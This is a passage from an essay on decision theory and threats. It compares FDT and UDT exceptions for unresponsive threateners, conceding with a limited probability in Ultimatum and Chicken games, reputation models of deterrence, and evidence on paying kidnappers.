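A drunk who says he will smash up the bar unless he gets another glass is an unresponsive threatener, so FDT recommends giving in to him. Whether the barman should make a general exception for drunks depends on how many sober people can act drunk. In one online discussion of blackmail, a participant found it deeply counterintuitive that stupidity could be a decisive advantage. Another pointed out that if rational agents benefit from seeming irrational, then seeming irrational becomes weaker evidence of being irrational, though perhaps not weak enough to ignore. With the running example's numbers, the barman should stop giving in once fewer than one in ten of the people making this threat are really out of control.

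The formula may even overstate the exception's value, because it assumes that conceding prevents the harm. A drunk who gets his glass may smash up the bar anyway. If he does so half the time, conceding to him saves only 40 on average instead of 90. Sober imitators reliably take their drink and leave, so each still costs 10. The exception then breaks even at four induced threats for each natural one instead of nine.

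In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin study a similar problem as a game of Chicken. A predictor moves first, and Alice sees his move before making her own. A normal predictor foresees her policy perfectly and responds with whatever is best for him. A "crazy" predictor goes straight whatever her policy is. Alice loses nothing if the predictor swerves and she goes straight, 1 if she yields to him, and 10 if they crash. These are the target's payoffs in the running example, divided by ten.

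When Alice sees the predictor going straight, she can't tell whether he is normal or crazy. If her policy is to go straight too, a normal predictor swerves and she crashes only into crazy ones, so she loses 10*p* on average, where *p* is the probability that the predictor is crazy. If her policy is to yield, both kinds go straight and she always loses 1. Yielding is better when *p* is above one in ten, that is, when there are fewer than nine normal predictors for each crazy one.

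Suppose *p* is one in five. Alice should yield, because yielding loses her 1, while going straight would lose her 2 on average. Four out of five predictors now exploit her, since they go straight only because she yields. So an exception can be worth having even though threateners exploit it, and an agent that refuses ever to be exploited may lose more by refusing than it would have lost to the exploiters.

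In another version, Alice expects the predictor to swerve and first thinks of crazy predictors when he doesn't. An "open-minded" agent then follows the policy it would have chosen at the start if it had thought of this possibility. If Alice would have given crazy predictors a probability above one in ten, she yields. A normal predictor foresees this, so he goes straight in order to give her the idea.

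Macé and colleagues show that an agent whose awareness grows in this way can't in general both follow the policy that looks best by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They would rather give up the safety. An agent that kept it would reconsider its policy only if doing so wouldn't make it exploitable. In this game, that agent would keep going straight and crash into every crazy predictor it met, even if it now thought they were common.

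In the model, Alice's policy can't change the share of predictors who are crazy. This is reasonable if they were born that way. But one reader of the essay objected that "crazy" could equally well describe a normal opponent who managed to commit first, and the number of such opponents depends on whether committing first benefits them. More normal predictors may also take an interest in Alice once they hear that she yields. If she starts with one crazy predictor and four normal ones, and the news attracts six more normal ones, only one in eleven is crazy and she should stop yielding.

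A threatener can make itself simple even more easily than it can make itself mad. Suppose two programs must divide 10 units. Each can read the other's code, and each names a whole number. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each program gets the number it named. Otherwise both get nothing. A sophisticated program names 5 against a copy of itself, but against a program that always names the same number, it names whatever gets it the most. It therefore names 1 against a single line of code that always names 9.

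The owner of the other program can thus earn more by replacing a sophisticated program with the single line. Here *k* is probably below zero, since the single line takes less work to write. If both owners do this, both get nothing. A comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes the same problem with "HawkBot", which always goes straight in Chicken. Yielding to HawkBot rewards people for becoming HawkBots. But an agent that never yields to HawkBot is itself a kind of HawkBot, and the two crash when they meet.

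The person who proposed the sophisticated program defended naming 1. If somebody entered the single line because of how the sophisticated program would respond, that program shouldn't give in, since its response affects whether the line is there at all. If nobody did, the line is there regardless, and refusing only loses the 1 unit. The proposer admitted to being unable to formalise this. The argument suggests that the target has been checking the wrong property, because what matters is why the opponent is simple, and the target can't learn that from the opponent's code.

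### Boulders

Samin's essay recommends treating a stone with "Threat" written on it exactly like an agent that makes the same threat. The target should respond to what its opponent does and ignore what goes on inside. The essay also says that a target that knows nothing about the other side's payoffs should simply not give in. (Where it does know them, Samin would have it give in with a limited probability.)

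A reader objected to this advice using the example of the driver and the boulder. The driver knows nothing about the boulder's payoffs, so the advice seems to imply that he shouldn't swerve, which is absurd. The reader added that the driver should also swerve for a charging animal too dim to model his thoughts, and that agents would then have an incentive to disguise themselves and to stop modelling others in any detail.

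Samin replied that FDT and UDT agents swerve to the extent that swerving doesn't affect how many boulders come their way, and don't swerve to the extent that it brings more. He later added the rule against swerving for any boulder that somebody had set rolling to influence drivers. He also suggested that a target who can't tell agents that turn into animals from real animals could sometimes use a tranquilliser gun. The reader had also asked whether anyone could state the theory formally enough to derive these verdicts, but nobody in the exchange did so.

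If all boulders are natural, an exception for them is safe, because nobody profits when a driver swerves. But suppose there is a garage at the bottom of the hill, and drivers who swerve into the ditch pay it 10 to pull them out. The garage owner can roll a boulder down the hill for 2 units of effort and make a profit of 8. Suppose one boulder a year falls naturally and he adds another twelve. If drivers swerve, they lose a total of 130 a year. If everyone knew that drivers never swerve, the owner would stop, and drivers would lose 100 a year to the natural boulder.

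Still, most people would tell a driver to swerve and then call the police. This is good advice, and it works by raising *k*. If the police catch the owner one time in three and fine him 30, a boulder costs him 12 on average and earns him 10, so he stops. Drivers can then swerve for everything. The police can also take weeks to find out where a boulder came from, while the driver has about two seconds. Thought experiments about threats rarely include any police, which may be one reason their conclusions seem so harsh.

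Samin asked the reader for a realistic example of agents disguising themselves in this way. Fake boulders are probably rare, so a better example might be a billing system that adds a penalty the staff say nobody can remove. To the customer, the penalty looks like an event that nobody chose. But somebody chose the rule, possibly because people tend to pay a charge they believe nobody can remove.

### Agents sent without authority to negotiate

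Another reader suggested that an agent could send a boulder instead of turning itself into one, by giving an envoy a demand to deliver and no authority to discuss it. The reader's example was customer service staff whose job is to send people away with nothing and never escalate the call. The firm in that example is refusing a demand rather than making one, so targets can use envoys too, as a shop does when it doesn't give its cashier a key to the safe.

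A target that pays envoys because they can't negotiate makes an exception that senders can exploit cheaply. If an envoy's wage is 4 per threat and the target pays 10, the sender keeps 6. The exception is also easy to make out of decency, since the envoy is only doing a job and arguing with him is useless and unkind.

A third reader thought the target should ask whether any agent stands to benefit from its giving in. If an agent turns itself into a rock for a single encounter but enjoys the proceeds afterwards, the target should still treat it as an agent. If an agent sends a rock or an envoy, the target is dealing with the sender. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), an essay about bargaining between artificial superintelligences (ASIs), similarly claims that very simple committed agents are either too stupid to have any power in such bargaining or the work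 of more intelligent beings, who are the real counterparts.

The sender might die or wipe his own mind, leaving a machine to make the demand. In the discussion of *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reader argues that this makes no difference, because refusing an unfair demand is a response to the earlier decision to make it, not to whatever remains of the person who decided. For an FDT agent, this is correct if the sender's decision depended on how the agent would answer. If it didn't, the machine is just a dangerous object, and the agent should compare 10 with 100.

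The same condition applies to ordinary envoys. A private parking firm whose clerks can't change its final demand benefits when a driver pays. But if the firm sends every driver the same letter regardless of how he would respond, the driver is in the same position as the shopkeeper facing the gang. His letter is natural, even though somebody wrote it to make him pay.

### What the test of origins requires

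Under Samin's rule, a target should yield only to boulders that nobody built to make it yield. To apply the rule, the target has to know whether somebody built the boulder, why, and whom he had in mind. Samin relaxes the last requirement. He says that if the builder expected some agents to swerve, the boulder is a threat and FDT agents won't give in to it, whether or not the builder tried to predict FDT-like agents in particular.

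Samin's rule is stricter than FDT. Suppose 999 drivers in a thousand always swerve, and the garage owner rolls his boulders because they do. The remaining driver follows FDT, and she meets the same boulders whatever her policy is. She loses 10 by swerving and 100 by holding her course, so FDT recommends swerving, but Samin's rule forbids it. His earlier answer, that agents should swerve to the extent that doing so doesn't lead to more boulders, agrees with FDT and seems better.

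*Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* raises a related difficulty. It begins with Yudkowsky's remark that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade but not from being able to respond to threats. When threatened, the agent would do better as a rock, because nobody has a reason to threaten a rock. The questioner, speaking as the threatener, replies that he does have a reason. He wants his other victims to keep believing that surrendering is their best option, and he will accept the loss from occasionally punishing a rock.

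In the running example, the threatener gains 10 from each victim who pays and loses 30 on each rock he punishes, so he comes out ahead as long as he has more than three paying victims for every rock. Yudkowsky's claim that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock allows for something like this, since it excludes opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding. But the case shows that threats can be induced by one target and natural for another. The victims who pay make it worthwhile to punish the rocks, and a rock can't prevent that by refusing to pay.

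Looking for the maker's intentions can also mislead a target in the other direction. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* has what its author came to see as a possibly fatal flaw in its argument. A target might make an exception for agents that turned themselves into rocks before realising that the target would make this exception. By definition, nobody can have become a rock because of the exception, so it seems to save the target from natural rocks without any downside. But if targets make it, becoming a rock is a winning strategy for those who don't know that it is one.

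A strategy can spread without anyone understanding why it succeeds. Suppose merchants give better terms to customers they believe are hot-tempered by nature. These customers prosper, their children grow up hot-tempered, and other people pick up their manner. None of them adopted it to influence the merchants, so they all pass the test of origins. Yet there are more of them than there would have been if the merchants had stood firm, so the merchants as a group induced the extra ones. Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent choosing its prior might consider the evolutionary processes that shaped the agents it will meet. An agent that does this should ask which temperaments have become more common because of concessions.

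Even when the target is right to look for intentions, it will sometimes misjudge them. If it mistakes a natural threat for a forgery, it refuses and loses 90 more than it had to. If it mistakes a forgery for a natural threat, it loses only 10 but encourages the forgers. An AI system trained to recognise exploitation would make both kinds of error.

The test doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose a forger loses 2 by making a forgery, which gets past the target with probability *b*. Suppose also that he has really bound himself to carry out the threat, and loses another 30 if the target refuses. He gains 10*b* − 30(1 − *b*) − 2 on average, which is positive only if *b* is above 80%. If the target catches more than one forgery in five, and the forgers know it, they all stop. The target can then wrongly refuse many natural threats and still benefit from the exception. If it refuses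 a fifth of them, it loses 28 on average per natural threat, compared with 100 if it made no exception.

A forger who can quietly back down when caught loses only the 2 he spent, so the target has to catch more than 80% of forgeries to deter him. The billing system is an example if some manager can always remove the penalty after all.

A test that is too weak to deter bound forgers can be worse than no test. Suppose the target catches one forgery in ten and mistakenly refuses one natural threat in ten. Forging is still profitable, so forgers continue. The target loses 19 on average per threat, natural or forged, compared with 10 if it paid every threat without testing. Refusing every threat becomes the better policy at a little over four forgeries per natural threat, compared with nine if there were no test.

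If forgery becomes common, targets will notice. A reader of *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that if most rocks had once been unfair bargainers who then hid their origins, everyone would come to suspect and refuse all rocks, and the disguise would stop working. This would hurt the forgers, but it would do more harm to a driver who had heard about the garage and then refused a boulder that had fallen naturally.

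## Giving in with a limited probability

A target can give in to any threat with a probability just low enough that making the threat isn't worthwhile, instead of refusing every threat or working out which threateners deserve an exception. Threateners who respond to incentives then won't threaten it, and when an unresponsive one does, the target will usually lose 10 instead of 100.

### Unfair offers

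The idea comes from Yudkowsky's story about dath ilan, in which children learn it by dividing sweets. Samin's essay extends it to threats. Suppose a responder in the Ultimatum game thinks that 5 of the 10 units is fair, but the proposer offers 4 and would keep 6. If the responder accepts with probability *p*, the proposer gets 6*p* on average, which is less than the 5 from a fair offer if *p* is below 5/6. So the responder accepts slightly less often than five times in six. If the offer is 1, the proposer would keep 9, so the responder accepts slightly less often than five times in nine.

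| Offer | Proposer keeps | Accept with probability just under | Responder's average | Average if it rejects everything below 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 3.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 71% | 2.14 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 63% | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 56% | 0.56 | 0 |

A proposer who makes any of these offers gets a little under 5 on average, so he would have done better to offer 5. A proposer can also use this rule against a responder who accepts nothing below 9. If he offers 9 slightly less than five times in nine, the responder gets a little under 5 on average and gains nothing by demanding 9.

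Readers of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay that tries the rule out in real life, object that it attracts no better offers than flatly refusing anything under 5, and may tempt optimists to make low offers. That's true, but the rule is meant to limit the damage when somebody makes a low offer anyway, perhaps because he honestly disagrees about what is fair. One reader asked why the responder shouldn't be greedier and accept with a probability equal to the square of the share it is offered. The proposer would then do best to offer two thirds of the money. The responder would accept that only four times in nine and average about 3, which is less than it gets by asking for a fair share.

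An earlier version of the idea, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), did not use randomization. Yudkowsky advised accepting a bargain that seems unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In his example, a fair deal gives each side 12 and no deal gives each side 8. An agent should turn down 11 for itself and 13 for the other side, because accepting would reward the other side for its demand, but it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other side.

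The word "slightly" is needed in both versions. One reader of the 2013 essay proposed a variant in which each side gets exactly what the other considers its fair share. Another replied that an agent would then lose nothing whatever it demanded, so it might as well make the demands that hurt you most. He called agents who break ties this way "pirates". To deter pirates, the proposer's average payoff has to fall slightly as its offer moves further from the fair one.

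### Committed drivers

Samin applies the same rule to a game of Chicken. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if they crash, each gets −100. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 2 on average, which Samin takes as the fair payoff.

Suppose the other driver has committed to going straight. If you swerve with probability *s*, he gets 5*s* − 100(1 − *s*) on average. This is less than the 2 he would average by tossing the coin when *s* is below 102/105, or about 97.1%. If you swerve 97% of the time, he averages 1.85 and you lose 3.97 on average. Always swerving would lose you only 1, but it would reward his commitment, and never swerving would lose you 100. A small chance of a crash is enough to make committing worse for him because he would lose far more in a crash than he could gain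 by committing.

### Plain threats

For a plain threat, the two sides don't first have to agree on a fair division. The target only has to keep its probability of conceding, *r*, below the chance of payment at which a threat becomes profitable. For a threatener that always carries out a refused threat, as before, this means

*r* < *c*/(*c* + *d*)

In the running example, the limit is 75%.

If a threatener that cannot back down makes the threat anyway, a target whose probability of conceding is at the limit loses 10 three times out of four and 100 otherwise, an average of 32.5. In general, the average loss is *d*(*c* + *h*)/(*c* + *d*). The table shows the results of both formulas for some of the earlier cases.

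| Case | Demand *d* | Harm *h* | Threatener's cost *c* | Concede with probability just under | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10 | 100 | 30 | 75% | 32.5 |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% | about $2,000 |
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | $150 million | 60% | $120 million |
| Alice and Bob | $1,000 | $10,000 | $500 | 33% | $7,000 |

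The rule helps most against the mechanical blackmailer, who has a million dollars of her own at stake. The target can pay her nearly every time, because even a remote chance of refusal makes her threat unprofitable. Alice risks only $500 to gain $1,000, so Bob has to refuse her two times out of three, and the rule saves him less than a third of what always refusing would cost.

Conceding with a probability just under 75% induces no threats and loses 32.5 on each natural one. An exception for unresponsive threateners loses 10 on every threat, natural or induced, so it is better than this policy only if it induces fewer than 2.25 threats for each natural one. When the alternative was flat refusal, the exception was better as long as it induced fewer than nine.

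The target also no longer has to find out who built the boulder. But if the target is certain that nobody did, it should concede. The wiki entry *Ultimatum game* (2016) similarly says you should give in only with a limited probability to a robot that someone designed to demand 9 of the 10 units, but you shouldn't turn down a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

### What the target has to know

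The limit depends on *c* and *d*, and the target has to estimate both. Suppose it believes that carrying out the threat costs the threatener 30, when the true cost is only 10. The limit should be 50%, but the target concedes 75% of the time, and the threatener makes 5 on average from each threat. If the target instead estimates 10 when the cost is 30, nobody can exploit it, but it loses an average of 55 on each natural threat rather than 32.5. A target that is unsure of the cost should therefore guess low.

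Threateners usually want to seem as if carrying out the threat would do them little harm, since that makes the threat easier to believe. But when the target follows this rule, a threatener that has visibly committed itself to the threat wants to seem as if carrying it out would be ruinous for itself, because the target will then give in more often.

Some threateners lose little by carrying out their threats. If a threatener loses 0.1 by deleting a stolen file and demands 10, the target can safely concede only 1% of the time, which is hardly different from refusing. If the threatener loses nothing, the target can never safely concede.

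The calculation also assumes that the threatener carries out every refused threat. A threatener that can back down risks nothing and collects 7.5 on average from a target that concedes 75% of the time. If bluffers can appear bound to their threats by giving up 4, the limit on the probability of conceding falls to 40%, as it did for the partly secret exception. The target then loses 64 on average to a threatener that is bound to carry out its threat.

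When a threatener can't tell targets apart, whether threats are profitable depends on how often all the targets concede. Suppose a target concedes 74% of the time, so that a threatener loses 0.4 on average by threatening it. If more than one in 26 targets always concedes and the rest behave like this one, threatening everybody is profitable. If half of them always concede, the others have to concede less than half the time to make threats unprofitable. *Ultimatum game* has a similar example. A responder that accepts offers of 3 seven times in ten leaves the proposer 4.90 on average, but if more than one responder in fourteen is a "dove" that accepts them nine times in ten, proposers do better by offering everyone 3 than by offering 5.

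The entry suggests this as a reason why people in experiments are harsher than the rule requires. They nearly always accept half, but they reject smaller offers increasingly often as the offers shrink, often enough that a proposer's average gain falls by roughly 70 to 80 cents for each dollar he cuts from the offer. The rule requires it to fall by only a few cents.

The threatener must also be unable to predict the dice. If it can predict them, it threatens only when the target is going to pay, and collects 10 three times out of four at no risk. A program that draws its random numbers from a seed in its own code is therefore poorly suited to the rule if others can read that code. It needs to draw the number after the threat arrives, from a source nobody can predict.

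The target then has to abide by the result. If the result is "refuse", Parfit's "So what?" applies as it does to any other refusal. If anything, the roll makes the refusal look more arbitrary, since the target would have given in to the same threatener on a different roll.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a case in which its author did abide by one, though with less at stake. Before a pay review, he told his boss that he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, and that he would stay with a probability of 90% after an average rating, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed. His boss didn't see the roll. The author had offered to make it verifiable, but the company didn't think this was necessary. He ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology firm,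 and one reader warned that in most other workplaces he would have got a reputation for playing nasty games.

### Second offers

The rule assumes that a rejection ends the matter. If the proposer can try again, he can do much better than 5. Samin gives the sequence in a reply to a reader. The proposer first asks for a 9:1 split. The responder accepts slightly less than five times in nine, and if it rejects, the proposer offers 5:5, which the responder accepts because it is fair. On average, the proposer gets

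9 × 5/9 + 5 × 4/9 = 7.22

and the responder gets 2.78. Samin rounds the first probability to a half, which makes the averages 7 and 3.

A more patient proposer can do better if the responder judges each offer separately. He asks for 9, then 8, then 7, then 6, and offers an even split only if the responder rejects all of these. He gets 8.33 on average, more than he would get from any single offer.

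If the responder accepts an unfair first offer with probability *p* and always accepts a fair second offer, a proposer who starts with the unfair offer gets 9*p* + 5(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 5 unless *p* is zero. To keep the proposer from gaining this way, the responder must either reject every unfair first offer or sometimes reject the fair offer that follows. If it accepts the unfair offer a third of the time, it must reject the fair one at least two times in five.

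Samin recommends rejecting unfair opening offers, explaining the rule, and deciding at random whether to accept only when the other side has reached its final offer. The reader who raised the problem wasn't satisfied, because people often have honest reasons for improving an offer. A buyer may have tried another seller and done worse than he expected, or either side may have learned something about what the goods are worth. Refusing to reopen talks would lose many good deals, but reopening them whenever the other side claims to have learned something would encourage it to make that claim even when it's false. Neither Samin nor the reader offered a rule that avoids both problems.

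In the 2013 essay, Yudkowsky warns that an agent must consider what the other side can get elsewhere. If the proposer can move on to another responder who uses the same rule without losing anything, he can keep asking for 9 until somebody accepts.

### Disagreements about what is fair

The rule wastes little when the two sides nearly agree on what is fair. Suppose each thinks it deserves 6 of the 10 units. The proposer offers 4 and would keep 6. The responder thinks the proposer deserves only 4, so it accepts just under two thirds of the time, and they waste a third of the money on average. If each thinks it deserves 8, the responder accepts only a quarter of the time and they waste three quarters.

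Some waste may be unavoidable. According to *Ultimatum game*, Yudkowsky proposed the rule in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining method can both give agents no reason to lie about what they want and reach the Pareto boundary, where neither side can gain without the other losing. The rule stays as close to the boundary as he could manage without rewarding lies.

In the story, the children waste less as they keep playing, because after some rounds in which one player has to work harder than the other, they gradually come to share an idea of what is fair and reject fewer offers. But agents that change their idea of fairness whenever others reject their offers can be exploited by anyone who keeps rejecting them. Samin thinks adjusting suits children playing with each other, but that an adult dealing with aliens probably shouldn't do it. A reader worried that if nobody adjusts,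 disputes over many issues at once could waste almost as much as flat refusal does. That seems a real danger, since two sides who disagree a little about each of ten issues may disagree a lot about the whole package.

### Whether a decision theory yields the rule

In one simple setting, UDT does recommend the rule. Suppose a UDT agent believes that 5% of threateners are unresponsive and have bound themselves, and that the rest know its probability of conceding and threaten only if they expect to profit. If the agent concedes just under 75% of the time, only the unresponsive threateners make threats, and it loses about 1.6 on average, compared with 5 for always refusing and 10 for always paying. It would switch to always paying if it thought that more than about 31% of threateners were unresponsive.

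But this setting assumes that threateners adapt to the target's policy and that the target doesn't adapt to theirs. Under the same assumption, UDT gives a different answer in the Ultimatum game. *Ultimatum game* considers an updateless responder facing a CDT or EDT proposer who can predict it. The responder does best by rejecting everything below 9, so UDT gives it no reason to settle for 5, and the proposer, having no better option, offers 9.

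If both players are updateless, each wants the other to adapt to it. According to the entry, nobody has derived a formal solution from scratch in any plausible system, and the rule is an informal suggestion of Yudkowsky's. The 5 comes from an outside idea of fairness. In the 2013 essay, Yudkowsky calls the definition of a fair outcome "magical" because utilities have no natural common scale on which to split them evenly.

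*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes part of the idea. Each player has a "fair set", the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. Whatever the others do, the player must have a response that keeps the outcome in its fair set, and these responses must vary smoothly enough with the others' actions. The essay proves that some outcome then lies in every player's fair set, and the players choose one that they can't all improve on without leaving those sets.

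In one of its examples, two players would each get 1 by cooperating fully and 0 by not cooperating at all, but each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit by which a player falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other get 0.1 less than 0.8. Both conditions are met when each player gets about 0.77. Although their demands are incompatible, the players lose less than a quarter of what full cooperation would have given them.

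The proof shows that unexploited agents can always find something to agree on if their fair sets meet the condition. It doesn't cover where the fair sets come from or why an FDT or UDT agent would have one, and according to the essay, players may find it perfectly fair to exploit others.

Yudkowsky defended the rule in an online discussion of commitment races, in which each side gains by committing itself before it learns what the other has committed to. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, replied that he didn't know how to generalise Yudkowsky's reasoning and build it into a decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic structural problem he couldn't resolve. He said he had been describing properties he thought a solution needed, and had no good way to derive a solution from first principles.

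## Repeated threats and single concessions

A threatener that can't examine how a target decides can still learn how the target answered earlier threats. This gives the target a reason to refuse that even a CDT agent can accept. In the running example, refusing a threatener that has bound itself costs 90 more than paying, but the target saves 10 for each later threat that the refusal deters, so refusing is worthwhile if it deters more than nine. Schwarz's victim, who was certain never to be in that situation again, had no such reason.

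### Unravelling from the last threat

In 1978 Reinhard Selten described a case in which this argument seems to fail. A chain store has branches in several towns and faces one possible competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to open a shop. Whenever one does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. Selten shared the common intuition that the chain should fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest.

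Backward induction gives the opposite answer, as Milgrom and Roberts (1982) explain in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. Suppose 20 threateners approach a target one after another, and each knows how the target answered the others. When the twentieth threatens it, the target has nobody left to deter, so it pays. Since the twentieth will be paid whatever happens to the nineteenth, refusing the nineteenth deters nobody, and the target pays again. The same reasoning applies back to the first threatener, so the target pays all 20 and loses 200. Even if it had refused the first fifteen, the sixteenth would still expect it to pay.

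The induction depends on the target paying the last threatener, as a CDT target would. An FDT target refuses even the last threatener if the threateners predict its answers by modelling how it decides, so the induction never starts. But if they look only at its record, its answer to the last threat can't affect whether it is threatened, so an FDT target pays too.

### A small chance that the target never pays

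Two papers in the same journal issue found that a little doubt about the target is enough to restore deterrence. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) assumes that competitors see a small chance that the chain prefers price wars. Milgrom and Roberts instead assume that competitors aren't sure they understand the chain, and allow a small chance that it follows a simple rule such as "always fight".

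An unbending target refuses every threat, and any other target is ordinary. An ordinary target would rather give in than refuse if it faced only one threat, but it can imitate an unbending one. In one of Kreps and Wilson's examples, the target is a chain store, and competitors decide in turn whether to enter its market. Each would gain as much from sharing the market as it would lose in a price war. Even if the competitors see only one chance in a thousand that the chain is unbending, each stays out as long as more than ten competitors are left.

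In the running example, deterrence fails earlier because the target loses much more by refusing a threat than it saves by deterring one. Suppose 20 threateners all carry out refused threats and think there is a one in ten chance that the target is unbending.

Only nine more threateners follow the eleventh. By refusing the eleventh, an ordinary target would lose an extra 90 and save at most 90 later, so it pays. The eleventh threatener faces a 10% chance of refusal and gains 10 × 0.9 − 30 × 0.1 = 6 on average, so it makes the threat.

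Ten others follow the tenth threatener, so a convincing refusal could save the target 100. In equilibrium, an ordinary target refuses this threatener one time in three. Including the chance that the target is unbending, the probability of refusal is 40%. The threatener would lose 6 on average by making a threat, so it doesn't make one.

If an ordinary target refuses one time in three, a refusal raises the chance that the target is unbending from 10% to 25%, just enough to make a later threatener indifferent between threatening and staying away. If it refused more often, a refusal would be too weak a signal to deter anyone near the end. If it refused less often, a refusal would deter everybody, so an ordinary target would want to refuse every time.

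The first nine threateners stay away for similar reasons. An ordinary target pays the eleventh threatener and the nine after it, and loses 100 instead of 200. An unbending target refuses the eleventh, loses 100 once, and has no further trouble.

The table gives the same method's results for other probabilities. Each time the chance that the target is unbending is divided by four, threats start about ten threateners earlier.

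| Chance that the target is unbending | Threateners still to come when threats start |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | no threats |
| 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 50 | 20 |
| 1 in 200 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 |

With 100 threateners and a one in a thousand chance, the first 60 leave the target alone. Milgrom and Roberts find that as the doubt about the chain shrinks towards zero, fights become extremely rare, but the chance that the prospect of a fight deters a competitor does not fall to zero. A target can therefore benefit from an untested reputation for a long time.

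The threateners themselves don't need to be uncertain about the target. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that deterrence can survive when every competitor knows that the chain is ordinary, as long as they aren't certain the others know it.

### What one concession costs

An unbending target never pays, so paying once proves that a target is ordinary. Suppose there are 30 threateners, the chance that the target is unbending is again one in ten, and the first threatener makes a threat by mistake. If an ordinary target pays, it loses 10 now and 290 to the other 29. If it refuses, it loses 100 now, the next 19 threateners stay away, and it pays the last ten 10 each, for a total loss of 200. Paying therefore loses 100 more overall, even though it saves 90 on the first threat.

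Kreps and Wilson admit that they designed their model so that reputations break easily, but they also think reputations are powerful partly because they are fragile. If observers concluded little from a target's occasional concession, they would also conclude little from its refusals.

The model has only one kind of threat, so it can't show how threateners would interpret an exception. Milgrom and Roberts consider rules under which a player repeats its past behaviour in similar circumstances, but real threateners have to decide what counts as similar. If a government pays for a hostage who needs surgery, kidnappers may conclude that it pays for sick hostages only, or for any hostage. The government can expect more kidnappings of sick people if they draw the first conclusion, and it has lost its whole reputation if they draw the second. An exception that a government announces in advance,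 with clear limits, may therefore do less damage than one it makes under pressure.

A reputation is also worth little to a target that cares mainly about the present. Kreps and Wilson analyze the case where the chain values each round less than the one before. In the running example, their result implies that an ordinary target pays the first threat if it values the next round at less than 90% of the current one. A minister who expects to lose the next election may reasonably pay, because she would get the credit for bringing the hostage home, while the benefits of refusing would go to her successor.

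If the threatener also returns repeatedly and has a reputation to protect, neither side wants to give in first. In Kreps and Wilson's model, each side is unsure how tough the other is, and both may keep fighting even when it is almost certain from the start that fighting will leave both worse off. Each round of fighting makes both sides look tougher to each other. If only one side expects to play again, the other has much less reason to hold out.

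All these results depend on which unlikely type of target the threateners think they might be facing. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could derive almost any behaviour by choosing that type cleverly, and game theory has no rule for choosing it. Their model makes it plausible that a record of refusals can deter threats, but estimating how many it deters requires evidence.

### Hostages valuable enough to break a pledge

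Governments that promise never to make concessions to hostage-takers rely on this kind of reputation. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to bind itself to such a promise. In their model, as Sandler and Arce (2003) describe it in *Terrorism & game theory*, the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely an attempt to seize hostages is to fail. The terrorists then attack if they expect to gain on average. The game can end with no attack, a failed attack, or a successful attack with or without concessions.

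The government makes its promise before it knows who the hostages will be. If the terrorists seize somebody important enough, the government loses more by refusing than by conceding, even after counting the damage that conceding does to its reputation. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent because the government may later have good reason to break it, even though making it was sensible.

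Suppose that paying a ransom of 10 leads to later demands that cost the government another 190. The government then refuses to pay for a hostage it values at 100, but pays for one it values at 300. If only one possible victim in ten is that valuable and kidnappers can't tell which, the promise to refuse deters them, because they gain 10 when the government pays and lose 30 when it refuses, an average of 10 × 0.1 − 30 × 0.9 = −26 per kidnapping. If they can tell, they seize only the valuable victims and get paid every time. They can also raise the ransom to nearly 110 before the government would rather refuse. An exception meant to protect valuable hostages therefore puts them in particular danger.

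Sandler and Arce doubt all four conditions that must hold for the policy to work as its supporters expect. The terrorists must believe the promise, both sides must be fully informed, protection must be good enough to make attempts fail, and the terrorists must gain nothing unless the government concedes. A later survey, *Terrorism* (Sandler and Arce, 2007), counts at least five unstated assumptions that seldom hold.

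The last of the four fails for groups that want publicity or martyrdom. If a group gains more from the publicity than it loses by harming a hostage, its announcement is a warning by Parfit's definition, and refusing can't deter the group.

Even the governments firmest in refusing hostage takers' demands have made exceptions. The Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974. Sandler and Arce conclude that a government that wants to keep its promise not to concede has to limit its own discretion, for instance through a constitutional amendment or heavy penalties for breaking the promise. Schelling described commitment devices of this kind. If Israel had adopted one, it would have had to refuse the exchange at Maalot despite the risk to the children.

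### Evidence from kidnappings

The strongest statistical evidence against concessions comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions and counted kidnappings over time. Their model allows the underlying rate of kidnappings to jump at unknown dates, which helps separate the effect of concessions from general changes in terrorism. They estimate that kidnappers' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013, depending on the group of countries.

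In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), a press release from the researchers' university, Sandler says that each time a government gets one hostage back by giving in, kidnappers take roughly one more. If the government also paid for each new hostage, someone would always be in captivity.

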